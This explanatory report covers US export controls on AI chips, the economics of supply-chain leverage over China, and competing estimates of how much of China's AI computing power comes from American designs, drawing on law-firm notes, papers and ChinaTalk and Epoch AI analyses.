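# US–China Dependency over AI Computing Power, and Whether It Can Be Restricted

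## What is AI computing power, and how does the United States restrict it?

AI computing power, or compute, is the capacity of specialized chips to do the arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the leading chips. China's AI companies depend on many of these chips, which they buy, rent in foreign data centers or obtain illegally. Since October 2022, the US government has required exporters to get a license before shipping the most powerful AI chips to China. An export license is permission to send a controlled item to a given buyer, place or use. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules and has changed them every year since 2022.

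The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026) describes the controls as intended to restrict China's access to advanced chips and AI computing, and to slow the growth of a Chinese industry able to make such chips. People in Washington and the chip industry disagree about whether restrictions are the right way to pursue these aims. Some favor selling chips to China so that its firms keep relying on American suppliers. Others argue that sales fill gaps China cannot yet fill alone, and that Beijing will reject American chips once China's own are good enough.

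### Training and inference

An AI model is a program made up of a long series of mathematical operations. Its developers choose the operations and their arrangement, but the program produces nonsense until they train it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes training as feeding the model large quantities of data while an algorithm scores its outputs and adjusts numerical parameters called weights, which set how heavily the result of each operation counts. Training a leading model takes a large cluster of chips working together. The finished weights are valuable because competitors can often learn a model's basic design from public documents, but would have to pay to repeat the training to produce equally good weights.

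Inference is the running of a finished model. Each user request sends new data through the model's operations without changing its weights. One answer takes very little computation compared with a training run, but the total grows with each user and request, and a single task involves a great many requests when a model works on it for hours as an agent. A company with a fixed stock of chips therefore has to divide it between training its next model and running its current one.

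Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. Graphics processing units (GPUs), first built for video games, suit this work because they do huge numbers of small calculations at once. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the speed of Nvidia's data-center chips in 16-bit arithmetic doubled about every 17 months, while the computing demand of large AI models doubles every 6 to 10 months. Developers have made up much of the difference by buying more chips, so the number of chips a country can get matters as well as their quality.

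### From design to data center

No single company or country makes an AI chip from start to finish. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, using specialized software that also comes largely from American firms, and pays other companies to manufacture them. By 2025, the best data-center chip from its American rival AMD was 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's in 16-bit arithmetic, but Del Sozzo and colleagues judged the margin too small to threaten Nvidia's dominance. They credit much of that dominance to CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, which is more efficient and more widely used than its competitors' equivalents.

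Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes Nvidia's chips, mainly in Taiwan. TSMC depends on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. For the finest patterns it needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands sells. The Dutch government does not let ASML sell them to China. According to *Balancing the Ledger*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, this should in principle prevent Chinese factories from making the two most advanced generations of chips, which the industry labels three and two nanometers. American and Japanese companies supply many of the other machines in a chip factory.

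A processor also needs memory close by. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed beside the processor. It comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. This stage has grown more important because memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. The size and bandwidth of memory in Nvidia's data-center chips doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, and a fast processor with slow memory spends much of its time waiting for data. After packaging, in which a manufacturer joins processor and memory into one unit, the chips go into servers and the servers into data centers. The data center's operator decides who may use them. The operator may be an American cloud company, but it may also be a firm in Malaysia or the Gulf that rents capacity to customers anywhere in the world.

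So the US government has direct authority over chip design, some of the chipmaking machines and American cloud companies. It needs cooperation from Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan to control the rest. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, described the United States and a small number of democratic allies as the sole producers of advanced chips and of many inputs to them, and said this concentration made it possible to use export controls to stop the technology from spreading. That depends on those governments agreeing, and the United States had to negotiate with the Netherlands and Japan to bring their controls on chipmaking machines into line with its own.

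### How regulators and researchers count compute

A rule that covers "powerful" chips needs a number. US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of each operation. The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to represent a number; shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process. The official formula reads:

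TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second) × (bit length)

The formula includes the 2 because each such step contains two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Nvidia's H100, the chip used to train many of the leading models of 2023 and 2024, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives a TPP of about 15,800. In 16-bit arithmetic the H100 performs half as many operations on numbers twice as long, so the result is the same. If a chip's results differ between bit lengths, its TPP is the highest of them.

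The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800, and the H100's is more than three times that. A second test covers smaller chips, using performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 falls under the strictest controls if its density reaches 5.92. Without this test, a manufacturer could stay under the main threshold by making smaller chips and selling more of them. A lower band of controls begins at a TPP of 2,400 for chips of moderate density. Nvidia designed its H20 for the Chinese market with a TPP of about 2,370.

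That margin shows how closely a company can design a chip to a threshold. A threshold can also leave the buyer with a much weaker chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the B300, Nvidia's most powerful chip of 2025, had 23.6 times the TPP of the H20. After Washington agreed to let Nvidia export the H200, a close relative of the H100 with more memory, the gap fell to 3.54 times. These ratios compare individual chips and don't account for how many each country has.

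Researchers measure total compute in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same combined peak 8-bit speed. An H20 is about 0.15 of an H100, so a million H20s equal roughly 150,000 H100-equivalents. Legal thresholds are also easier to picture in this unit. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power applies above 12,000,000 TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. That threshold equals about 760 H100s.

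These conversions are rough. The B300's very high TPP comes from 4-bit arithmetic, so by 8-bit speed it equals fewer H100s than the ratio of 3.54 suggests. Both measures also describe a theoretical peak and ignore memory, the connections between chips and the quality of the software, so two clusters with the same number of H100-equivalents can perform quite differently in practice.

### How American law reaches a foreign seller

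The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president power to regulate exports, and the president exercises it mainly through the Commerce Department. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, on which AI chips above the thresholds have the number 3A090. Whether a sale needs a license depends on four things:

- **Item.** The exporter checks whether the product is on the list, and under which number.
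- **Destination.** BIS sorts countries into groups. China belongs to one called D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo.
- **End user.** Some buyers need a license wherever they are. BIS names many of them on its Entity List, which includes Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.
- **End use.** A purpose, such as building a supercomputer in China, can trigger the requirement even for an item that could otherwise go without a license.

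The restrictions on end users now extend beyond named companies. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced AI chips to any company that is headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent is, even if the chips are going to a third country. An exporter therefore needs a license to ship them to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany, just as it would to ship them to the parent in Beijing. BIS restated this requirement in guidance of May 31, 2026, which is summarized in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

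A license requirement differs from a ban because BIS can approve applications. Its published review policy sets whether applications face a presumption of approval, case-by-case review, or a presumption of denial. The government can open or close a market by changing this policy, without changing the list of controlled chips.

Most AI chips are made in Taiwan, so these controls would do little if they covered only goods shipped from the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends them to some goods made abroad. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2024), a foreign-made product falls under US export law if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software. It also falls under US export law if it is made in a factory where some essential piece of equipment is itself the direct product of such technology, regardless of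 where that equipment was built.

Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip with a TPP of 10,000 and asks a Taiwanese factory to make it. The factory uses testing machines based on American technology, and it knows that the chip exceeds the threshold and that the customer is headquartered in China. It therefore needs a US license, even though no American company is a party to the sale and the chip will never enter the United States. BIS first used the rule on a large scale against a Chinese chip buyer in 2020, when it extended it to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei.

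A foreign factory has reason to comply because BIS can put it on the Entity List, which would cut it off from the American machines, parts and software it uses in production. The threat works as long as the factory cannot replace them.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The October 2022 controls covered both AI chips and the machines for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified them by citing China's military modernization and surveillance. It put them into force quickly because, as it later explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. A chip needed a license only if it had both a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and a fast connection to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections and sold China the A800 and H800. BIS closed this loophole in October 2023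 by dropping the connection test and adding a test for performance density. It also extended the controls to more countries and to Chinese-owned companies abroad. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment.

By then Chinese companies were buying chips through subsidiaries in countries the controls did not cover. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration responded with the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licenses for chip exports worldwide. The rule exempted 18 close partners, made denial the default for China, Russia and North Korea, and capped the total computing power most other countries could import. It also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced American models whose developers keep the weights private. Foreign governments resented being placed in the middle group, and some American companies called the rule too restrictive.

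In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but did not repeal it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found a year later that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, and that the announcement was also a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. For 18 months, exporters were legally subject to a worldwide licensing system that the government had said it would not enforce.

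In January 2026, BIS reopened sales of the H200 to China by moving applications from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) interprets this as a sign of willingness to replace strict exclusion with "managed access." In November, BIS issued a rule on remote access, the use of chips in a distant data center over a network. Since 2009, it had held that renting out computing power was not an export (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). The new rule requires a license for chips going to data centers that supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, and for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It also rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule but keeps that rule's worldwide reach over foreign-made AI chips.

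## How could control of computing power make one country dependent on another?

Export controls give Washington power over China only to the extent that China needs American chips and cannot replace them. A buyer is dependent on a supplier when ending their trade would hurt the buyer much more than the supplier. This dependency gives the supplier leverage, the power to change the buyer's behavior by threatening to cut off supply. Economists and political scientists worked out this logic long before modern AI, mostly from cases involving grain, oil and bank payments.

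### Unequal dependence as a source of power

The economist Albert Hirschman gave an early account of this kind of dependence in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), drawing on Nazi Germany's trade with smaller countries in southeastern Europe. Germany bought so much of their exports that they could not quickly have found other customers, but it could have managed without any one of them. Hirschman called the resulting power the influence effect of trade. He also described a supply effect, in which a country uses trade to stockpile resources and shifts its business toward reliable partners. The economist Barry Eichengreen, writing on interest.co.nz, sees the supply effect today in countries' efforts to become self-sufficient in semiconductors.

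A country can import a great deal and still be hard to coerce. Keohane and Nye (2012), in *Interdependence in World Politics*, a chapter of a book first published in 1977, explain this by distinguishing sensitivity from vulnerability. Sensitivity is how much a country suffers from an outside change before it alters its policies. Vulnerability is how much it still suffers after adjusting as well as it can. Two countries that each import 35 percent of their oil are about equally sensitive to a price rise, but if only one can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost, the other is more vulnerable. Similarly, the share of American chips in Chinese data centers indicates China's sensitivity, but judging its vulnerability also requires knowing how much time and money China would need to get the same computing another way.

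Keohane and Nye illustrate the difference with American grain sales to the Soviet Union between 1972 and 1975. Soviet purchases sharply raised grain prices in the United States, so the American economy was highly sensitive to them. But the United States could store unsold grain or give it away as food aid, while the Soviet Union would have had to slaughter livestock and eat less meat without the imports. The United States therefore had the advantage, as long as interest groups that profited from the trade did not control its policy.

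Governments tend to apply economic pressure where dependence is lopsided. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) compared episodes of coercion with all 3,160 pairs among 80 economies. Highly unequal pairs, which scored above 0.8 on its index of asymmetry, made up 31 percent of the total but 71 percent of the episodes. The country applying the pressure had the advantage in 32 of 36 decisions to start a dispute. Weaker countries sometimes retaliate, and the retaliating country had the advantage in only three of nine such decisions. In 2022 trade data, the United States had the advantage over every other economy in the sample, including China. These figures describe trade as a whole, and a country with an overall advantage can still be weak in a single product.

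How much a coercer can extract depends on the difference between the two sides' pain. In the bargaining model of *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026), the concession that ends a trade crisis is:

concession = ½ × (political pressure on the target − political pressure on the coercer)

If the pressure on the target is 6 and the pressure on the coercer is 2, the target concedes 2. The model also includes a norm against giving in, which lets a government endure some shortage before it feels any pressure at home. If that norm reduces the pressure on the target from 6 to 3, the concession shrinks to 0.5. A government can therefore weaken a threat by persuading its public to tolerate the shortage, even if it has found no replacement chips.

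### Weaponized interdependence

Keohane and Nye dealt mainly with what two countries could do to each other. Farrell and Newman (2019) looked at the networks through which whole industries do business. Companies seeking efficiency tend to route their activity through a few hubs, and each new user makes a hub more useful to the next. SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments, began in the 1970s as a cooperative of Western banks and by 2016 linked some 11,000 institutions. Its founders wanted cheaper and safer messages, but they also created a point where governments could monitor or block much of the world's banking.

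Farrell and Newman call the use of such hubs for coercion "weaponized interdependence." A state with authority over a hub can collect information that passes through it (the panopticon effect). It can also cut others off from the hub or penalize them for using it (the chokepoint effect). Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network "to gain a bargaining advantage over others."

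To use a hub on its territory to watch other countries or cut them off, a state needs laws and agencies that can compel the hub's owners to act. The United States had these in finance, and with its European allies it used SWIFT for both purposes. It also used the internet for surveillance on a huge scale, but according to Farrell and Newman it lacked the domestic institutions to make American internet companies cut other countries off. Rented compute was once in a similar position because Washington had jurisdiction over American cloud companies but did not count their rentals as exports.

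The supply chain for compute has several such hubs, from ASML's lithography machines to Nvidia's processors, and *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) says that one stage cannot replace another. A company cannot make up for a missing lithography machine by buying more memory, so each stage is a separate point of control. By contrast, Farrell and Newman see no single point from which to control the oil market, because it has so many sellers.

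The comparison with SWIFT is imperfect, though. SWIFT's operators can inspect or stop each payment message because every one passes through their system, whereas Nvidia and TSMC handle a chip only once, before it belongs to someone else.

### Does compute meet the conditions for a chokepoint?

A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain that one country or its allies dominate and that others cannot soon replace. In *How to Fight an Economic War*, Fishman (2026), who directs a center on economic power at the Council on Foreign Relations, sets three conditions that an advantage must meet and warns that using one that doesn't meet them drives business away and achieves nothing.

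For control of computing power to make one country dependent on another, a single country or a coalition of close allies must hold a dominant share of the market. Fishman puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market above 85 percent, which is close to the dollar's role in nearly 90 percent of foreign exchange transactions. By contrast, the United States accounts for only about 13 percent of world imports, which helps explain why its tariffs have often failed to coerce. AI chips therefore meet the condition worldwide, and so do several stages of chipmaking if the allies act together. Rented computing power is less concentrated, with four American companies holding a little over 70 percent of the world cloud market. World shares can also overstate China's dependence, because China has its own chip designers and cloud companies. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that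 China is one of two countries that together control about 90 percent of the computing power behind the leading AI systems.

A country is more dependent on a supplier it cannot quickly replace. Early in 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its medical masks from China, and when Beijing curbed exports, American shops ran out. But masks are simple to make, and American factories quadrupled their output of one important type within a year. A rare-earth mine takes nine years to start producing. Advanced chips are more like rare earths than masks, since a rival needs factories, machines and memory that it may not be able to buy. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) argues that the strength of a chokepoint depends on market share but also, to a large degree, on the cost of switching, the time needed to test and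 approve a new supplier's parts, the buyer's inventories, and the time needed to build new capacity.

Unlike oil or grain, chips are not used up, so a country that loses its chip imports can keep using the chips it has. It falls behind as its needs grow. If a developer's need for compute doubled every ten months and its stock of chips stayed the same, it would have half of what it needed after ten months and a quarter after twenty. So a chip cutoff does little damage in its first weeks and a lot in its second year, which gives the target time to respond. A buyer can also combine larger numbers of weaker chips, though this takes more electricity and engineering.

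Trade restrictions give a country leverage when they hurt the target more than the country imposing them. Canada sends more than 75 percent of its exports to the United States and has no quick alternative, but American tariffs on Canada also hurt Americans, who rely on Canadian fuel and car parts. Washington eventually exempted most of those imports. A chip cutoff reduces Nvidia's sales, but it deprives a Chinese developer of the means to build its next model, which is probably the larger loss. The balance changes when the target can retaliate by restricting a different product. By Fishman's account, after Beijing announced sweeping limits on goods containing its rare earths in 2025, Washington withdrew a new export control and began easing restrictions on Nvidia's chips. Farrell and Newman conclude in *The Weaponized World Economy* that the United States must now defend itself in a world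 where other powers have chokepoints too.

Compute therefore comes close to meeting all three conditions if we consider only chips. It meets the third least well, because governments bargain over everything they trade.

### Owning chips, renting them and buying a model's output

A country can depend on foreign compute in three ways. Its companies can own foreign chips, rent time on chips that somebody else runs, or pay for the output of a foreign model without handling the computing themselves. These arrangements differ greatly in how much the supplier can take back later.

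| Form of dependence | What the buyer keeps after a cutoff | What the supplier can still withdraw | What the supplier can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning foreign chips | Working chips | Future chips, repairs, software updates | Very little |
| Renting foreign capacity | Data and model weights it has copied elsewhere | All further computing, at once | Who rents, how much and when |
| Buying a foreign model's output | Answers it has already received | The model itself, at once | The requests and the answers |

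A chip that has been sold keeps working even if relations between the two countries break down. The seller can refuse to supply newer chips or software updates, which matters more as the chips age, but it cannot remotely switch off an ordinary chip or easily find out what it is being used for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls depend on being able to check who uses a chip, and for what, after the sale. The controls do not provide a way to do this.

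A company that rents out computing power has more control over its customers than one that sells chips, because it can close a customer's account and stop its training run the same day. Washington can direct an American data center operator to do this far more easily than a Malaysian one. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centers outside the United States, suggests that authority over American operators may be Washington's second most far-reaching means of influencing AI abroad, after its controls on chips. It adds that Washington would probably have to negotiate the use of this authority with the countries that host the data centers.

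On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everybody that night. The department ended the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of government measures. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the episode showed that the country that produces a model can withdraw access to it within days and regardless of alliances.

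Of the companies that supply computing power, those that sell model output also see the most of what their customers do. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent to break into about thirty organizations, and attributed the campaign with high confidence to the Chinese state. It could reconstruct what the attackers had done because the work had run through its own systems. If the attackers had run a model on their own chips, no American company would have been able to watch them.

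Models with open weights, which anyone can download, are an exception. Their developers can stop releasing new versions but cannot recall a model that someone has already downloaded, just as a seller cannot recall a chip that someone already owns. Chinese companies now lead in releasing such models, so Chinese users have a substitute for the output of American models, though a weaker one on some tasks. British and American government testers ran Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a simulated network attack of 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5.

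### When does a buyer stop depending on a foreign supplier?

A small model brings price and risk together. Its numbers are illustrative and do not estimate China's actual costs. Suppose that foreign compute costs 1 per unit and domestic compute costs *c*, which is higher. With probability *p* the supplier cuts the buyer off, and the buyer then loses *L* for each unit it relied on. The expected cost of foreign compute is 1 + *pL*, so the buyer stays with the foreign supplier only while:

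*pL* < *c* − 1

The left side is the expected loss from a cutoff, and the right side is the extra price of domestic compute. If *c* is 2.5 and *L* is 6, the buyer keeps buying foreign compute as long as *p* is below 1.5 ÷ 6, or 0.25. The expected cost of foreign compute is 1.6 at a 10 percent risk of a cutoff, which is below the domestic price of 2.5, but it rises to 2.8 at a 30 percent risk, making domestic compute the better choice.

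*L* depends on whether a company owns or rents its chips. A company that owns them keeps most of its capacity after a cutoff, so its loss might be 2, and it would stay with the supplier until the risk of a cutoff reached 75 percent. A company that rents loses all its capacity at once, so it would leave at a much lower risk. The supplier therefore faces a trade-off, because a large potential loss gives it leverage but is also the buyer's main reason to go elsewhere.

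Real buyers can also split their orders between foreign and domestic suppliers. Suppose the risk is 20 percent, still below the limit, and a buyer that gets a quarter of its compute at home would lose 3 instead of 6, because its most important work could continue. Relying wholly on the foreign supplier has an expected cost of 2.2. Splitting the order costs 1.375 and adds an expected loss of 0.6, for a total of 1.975. The buyer therefore starts building a domestic alternative well before it would give up foreign compute altogether. Fishman describes China's payment system, CIPS, as this kind of insurance. It is much smaller than SWIFT, but China could expand it quickly in a crisis.

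### Why threats weaken the leverage behind them

A supplier uses leverage by convincing the buyer that a cutoff may come, which raises *p*, the buyer's estimate of that risk. If a threat raises the estimate from 10 percent to 30 percent, the supplier may win a concession this year, but domestic compute also becomes the buyer's better choice from then on. The supplier loses its leverage once the buyer switches.

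The case of ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, shows how much leverage a country can have over a foreign company that depends on its chips. In 2018 the United States cut ZTE off from American parts, including Qualcomm's chips, and within weeks the company announced that its main operations had ceased. It survived because Xi Jinping asked President Trump for a reprieve. But Farrell and Newman, writing the following year, thought the cutoff had led the Chinese government to reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers and to push for an industry of its own.

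Such spending lowers *c* over time, because each order for a domestic chip helps pay for factories and gives engineers practice with local software. If *c* falls from 2.5 to 1.9 in the example, the buyer will tolerate a risk of only 15 percent, and if it falls to 1.3, only 5 percent. A risk the buyer once ignored then becomes a good reason to leave, even if the supplier has made no new threats. Restrictions also lead countries that were not targeted to build alternatives. The sanctions on Russia after it annexed Crimea in 2014 prompted China to build CIPS, and European governments are paying for "sovereign clouds" out of reach of American orders.

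Dependence can erode slowly. Farrell and Newman expect countries to stay in a network until the disadvantages of staying outweigh the benefits, and software written for one company's chips, such as Nvidia's CUDA, makes leaving harder. Buyers also stay when the alternatives look just as risky. In the three years after the G7 countries froze Russia's central bank reserves, the dollar's share of international payments grew at the expense of the euro, the pound and the yen, whose governments had joined the freeze. Agreement among allies can thus keep a buyer from switching to another ally's product, but it does not stop a country as large as China from developing its own.

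Whether using up leverage is a mistake depends on the government's goal. Fishman gives the example of a possible Chinese attack on Taiwan. If Washington wants to deter an attack, it should let China's dependence grow and keep a cutoff as a threat. If it wants to make China less capable of attacking, it should deny China the technology now and accept that its leverage will shrink. A government that tries to do both by tightening its rules gradually gives the target time to adapt.

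Supporters of early denial answer the paradox by arguing that lost leverage would matter little if the United States used the time it gained to build AI that secured a lasting lead. In *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, a post in his newsletter Programmable Mutter, Farrell suspects that this belief lay behind the Biden administration's controls. He doubted in 2025 that such AI was close and that governments could control future technologies as tightly as officials hoped. AI has advanced quickly since then, which weakens his first doubt but not the second.

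### Why governments and companies choose differently

A company deciding where to get its compute counts its own losses from a cutoff, but not the harm to its customers, to the armed forces or to its government's freedom to act in a crisis. Suppose only 2 of the total loss of 6 falls on the company. It will then keep buying abroad until the risk of a cutoff reaches 75 percent, while its government would want it to stop at 25 percent. At a risk of 40 percent, foreign compute has an expected cost of 1.8 to the company and 3.4 to the country. Domestic compute costs 2.5, so the company buys abroad even though the country would be better off if it bought at home.

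The government can close the gap with a subsidy of a little over 0.7 per unit for domestic chips, with a tariff of the same size on foreign ones, or by telling companies what to buy. It has another reason to intervene, because each purchase of a domestic chip helps lower *c* for everyone, but the company that pays the high early price gets only part of that benefit. So Chinese companies may be eager to buy Nvidia's chips while Beijing discourages them from doing so.

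A similar conflict exists on the selling side. Nvidia earns money on every chip it sells to China and bears only a small part of any harm to American security. Under a ban, Nvidia would lose that revenue while the benefits would be spread across the country. Keohane and Nye's condition for using the grain trade as leverage therefore also applies to chips. Washington can bargain with chip sales only as long as the companies that profit from them do not set its policy. Farrell and Newman argue that the target country's ability to break away likewise depends partly on its government's independence from businesses that want to keep the foreign supplier.

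## How much of China's computing power comes from American technology?

American-designed chips probably supply about two-thirds of the computing power that Chinese companies can use. They supply about half of the computing power inside China, or about a third if smuggled chips are excluded. Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power range from about 5 to 14 percent, mostly because researchers count different things.

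### The chips Chinese companies own on paper

The lowest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), put Chinese companies' share of the world's leading AI compute at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, started with the number of chips that Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei had sold, then divided them among owners using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' estimates and its own work on large data centers.

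Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned more than 70 percent of the world's AI computing power. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. All Chinese companies together had roughly a fifth as much as Google, and China's share of the world total had been falling. During 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of new computing power in China, after Washington tightened controls on the H20 and official exports paused. This ranking is based on the chips' rated speeds, which Huawei's chips may not reach in practice.

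The 5 percent figure excludes smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, so it is close to what China would have had without smuggling or overseas rentals.

### Two attempts to count everything

In 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, tried to include the missing parts. Two of its writers worked separately and compared results only at the end. Aqib Zakaria counted supply, and Nick Corvino worked out how many chips China would need for the AI work it does.

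Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have*, in ChinaTalk, counts about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, which Corvino's article rounds to 2.7 million. Legal imports and Chinese-made chips were easier to count because companies report sales. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, far more than any other imported model, but they add only 224,000 H100-equivalents because the H20 is slow at 8-bit arithmetic. Huawei's chips add about 700,000, and chips from Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and other Chinese designers add another 200,000.

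Nobody publishes figures for smuggling or foreign rentals, so Zakaria estimated them by simulation. Each of the 200,000 runs picked a random value for every unknown quantity from a range of plausible values, and the spread of the totals gave the final estimate. The results depend heavily on the ranges chosen. When US prosecutors accused executives of the server maker Supermicro of plotting to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China, that case alone raised the estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents. Rented capacity is even more uncertain. Zakaria asked the four largest American cloud companies how much of their compute serves Chinese customers, and none would answer. The final estimate of the total, at 90 percent confidence, is between 1.8 million and 4.8 million H100-equivalents.

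Corvino's calculation in ChinaTalk started from the work that Chinese AI systems do. Chatbots, business software, recommendation feeds, video generation and surveillance would together keep about 237,000 H100-equivalents running around the clock. Chips that serve users are busy only about 55 percent of the time, so China would need 431,000 of them. Training adds a pool of 128,000, for a minimum of about 558,000. Corvino then assumed that only 20 percent of all the chips China has bought are in use at any moment, because many are in transit, in reserve or waiting for a data center to open:

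558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

The total depends heavily on this last step. With 10 percent in use it would be 5.6 million, and with 30 percent it would be 1.9 million. The step also seems to count idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips that are waiting for work, while the 20 percent describes chips that are running. By Corvino's own figures, inference and training together keep about 271,000 H100-equivalents running on average over a year. Dividing that by 20 percent gives about 1.4 million, half the published result. The close match between the two estimates is therefore weak evidence that either is right, and the supply count deserves more trust.

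Official Chinese figures provide a rough check on how many chips are in the country. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025), a note from the consultancy Sinolytics, reports an official total of 788 quintillion 16-bit operations per second for June 2025, or about the capacity of 800,000 H100s. A reader's comment under Zakaria's article in ChinaTalk cites a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that gives twice that total for the end of the year. If the speech uses the same 16-bit measure, China had about 1.6 million H100-equivalents by then.

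### How the estimates fit together

Adding the channels one at a time accounts for most of the gap between 5 percent and 14 percent. The table uses Zakaria's medians and a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents. It counts all rented chips as American designs, which nearly all of them probably are.

| Channel | H100-equivalents added | Running total | Share of world total | American-designed share of running total |
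|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 0.46 million | 2% | 100% |
| Huawei chips | 700,000 | 1.16 million | 6% | 40% |
| Other Chinese chips | 200,000 | 1.37 million | 7% | 34% |
| Smuggled chips | 450,000 | 1.82 million | 9% | 50% |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1,030,000 | 2.84 million | 14% | 68% |

The second row covers the same chips as Epoch AI's ownership estimate, which includes chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei but not from smaller Chinese designers. The row's total of about 1.2 million H100-equivalents agrees with a separate Epoch AI report on smuggling, which found that documented smuggled chips came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, equal to roughly a quarter of what China had bought legally or made. Some agreement is expected, because Zakaria took many of the chip counts from Epoch AI's data.

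After that, the totals depend on researchers' estimates of smuggling and rentals. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling is 660,000, about 200,000 more than Zakaria's. For rentals, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud* gives bounds of 670,000 and 9 million but describes the lower one as more likely.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* counts AI compute by location. It reports that 72 percent of the compute added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The figures come from a database of customs records and domestic production that Epoch AI opened in October 2026. China's share is about twice its share in the ownership estimate and close to the 9 percent in the table for all chips inside China. Smuggling probably explains much of the gap between the location and ownership estimates, because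 a chip missing from Nvidia's sales to China can still pass through Chinese customs as part of a server.

The figures also depend on the date. Zakaria counted 650,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, but Epoch AI's estimate of total sales had reached 907,000 by the end of March 2026. The extra chips would add nearly 200,000 H100-equivalents. World totals are also growing quickly, so a percentage for the end of 2025 is a poor guide to the end of 2026.

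The American share of China's computing power is less uncertain than the total amount. American designs would still provide 52 percent of the compute available to Chinese companies if smuggling, rentals and legal imports were all at the bottom of Zakaria's ranges and Chinese production were at the top. With the opposite assumptions, they would provide 87 percent. Even the Chinese-made part relies on foreign suppliers. An Epoch AI study of Huawei's production found that the company supplements scarce Chinese high-bandwidth memory with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory.

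These shares overstate how much compute China would lose immediately. If every foreign data center stopped serving Chinese customers tomorrow, Chinese companies would lose about 36 percent of the compute in the table, but the American chips already in China, another 32 percent, would keep running.

*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. It estimates that strict enforcement against rentals and smuggling, together with an end to H200 licenses, would raise the American advantage in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. If the American total stayed the same, Chinese firms would have half as much compute as they otherwise would.

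### The H200s that did not arrive

The American share might have risen in 2026, after Washington reopened H200 sales to China. But *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered the mainland by November.

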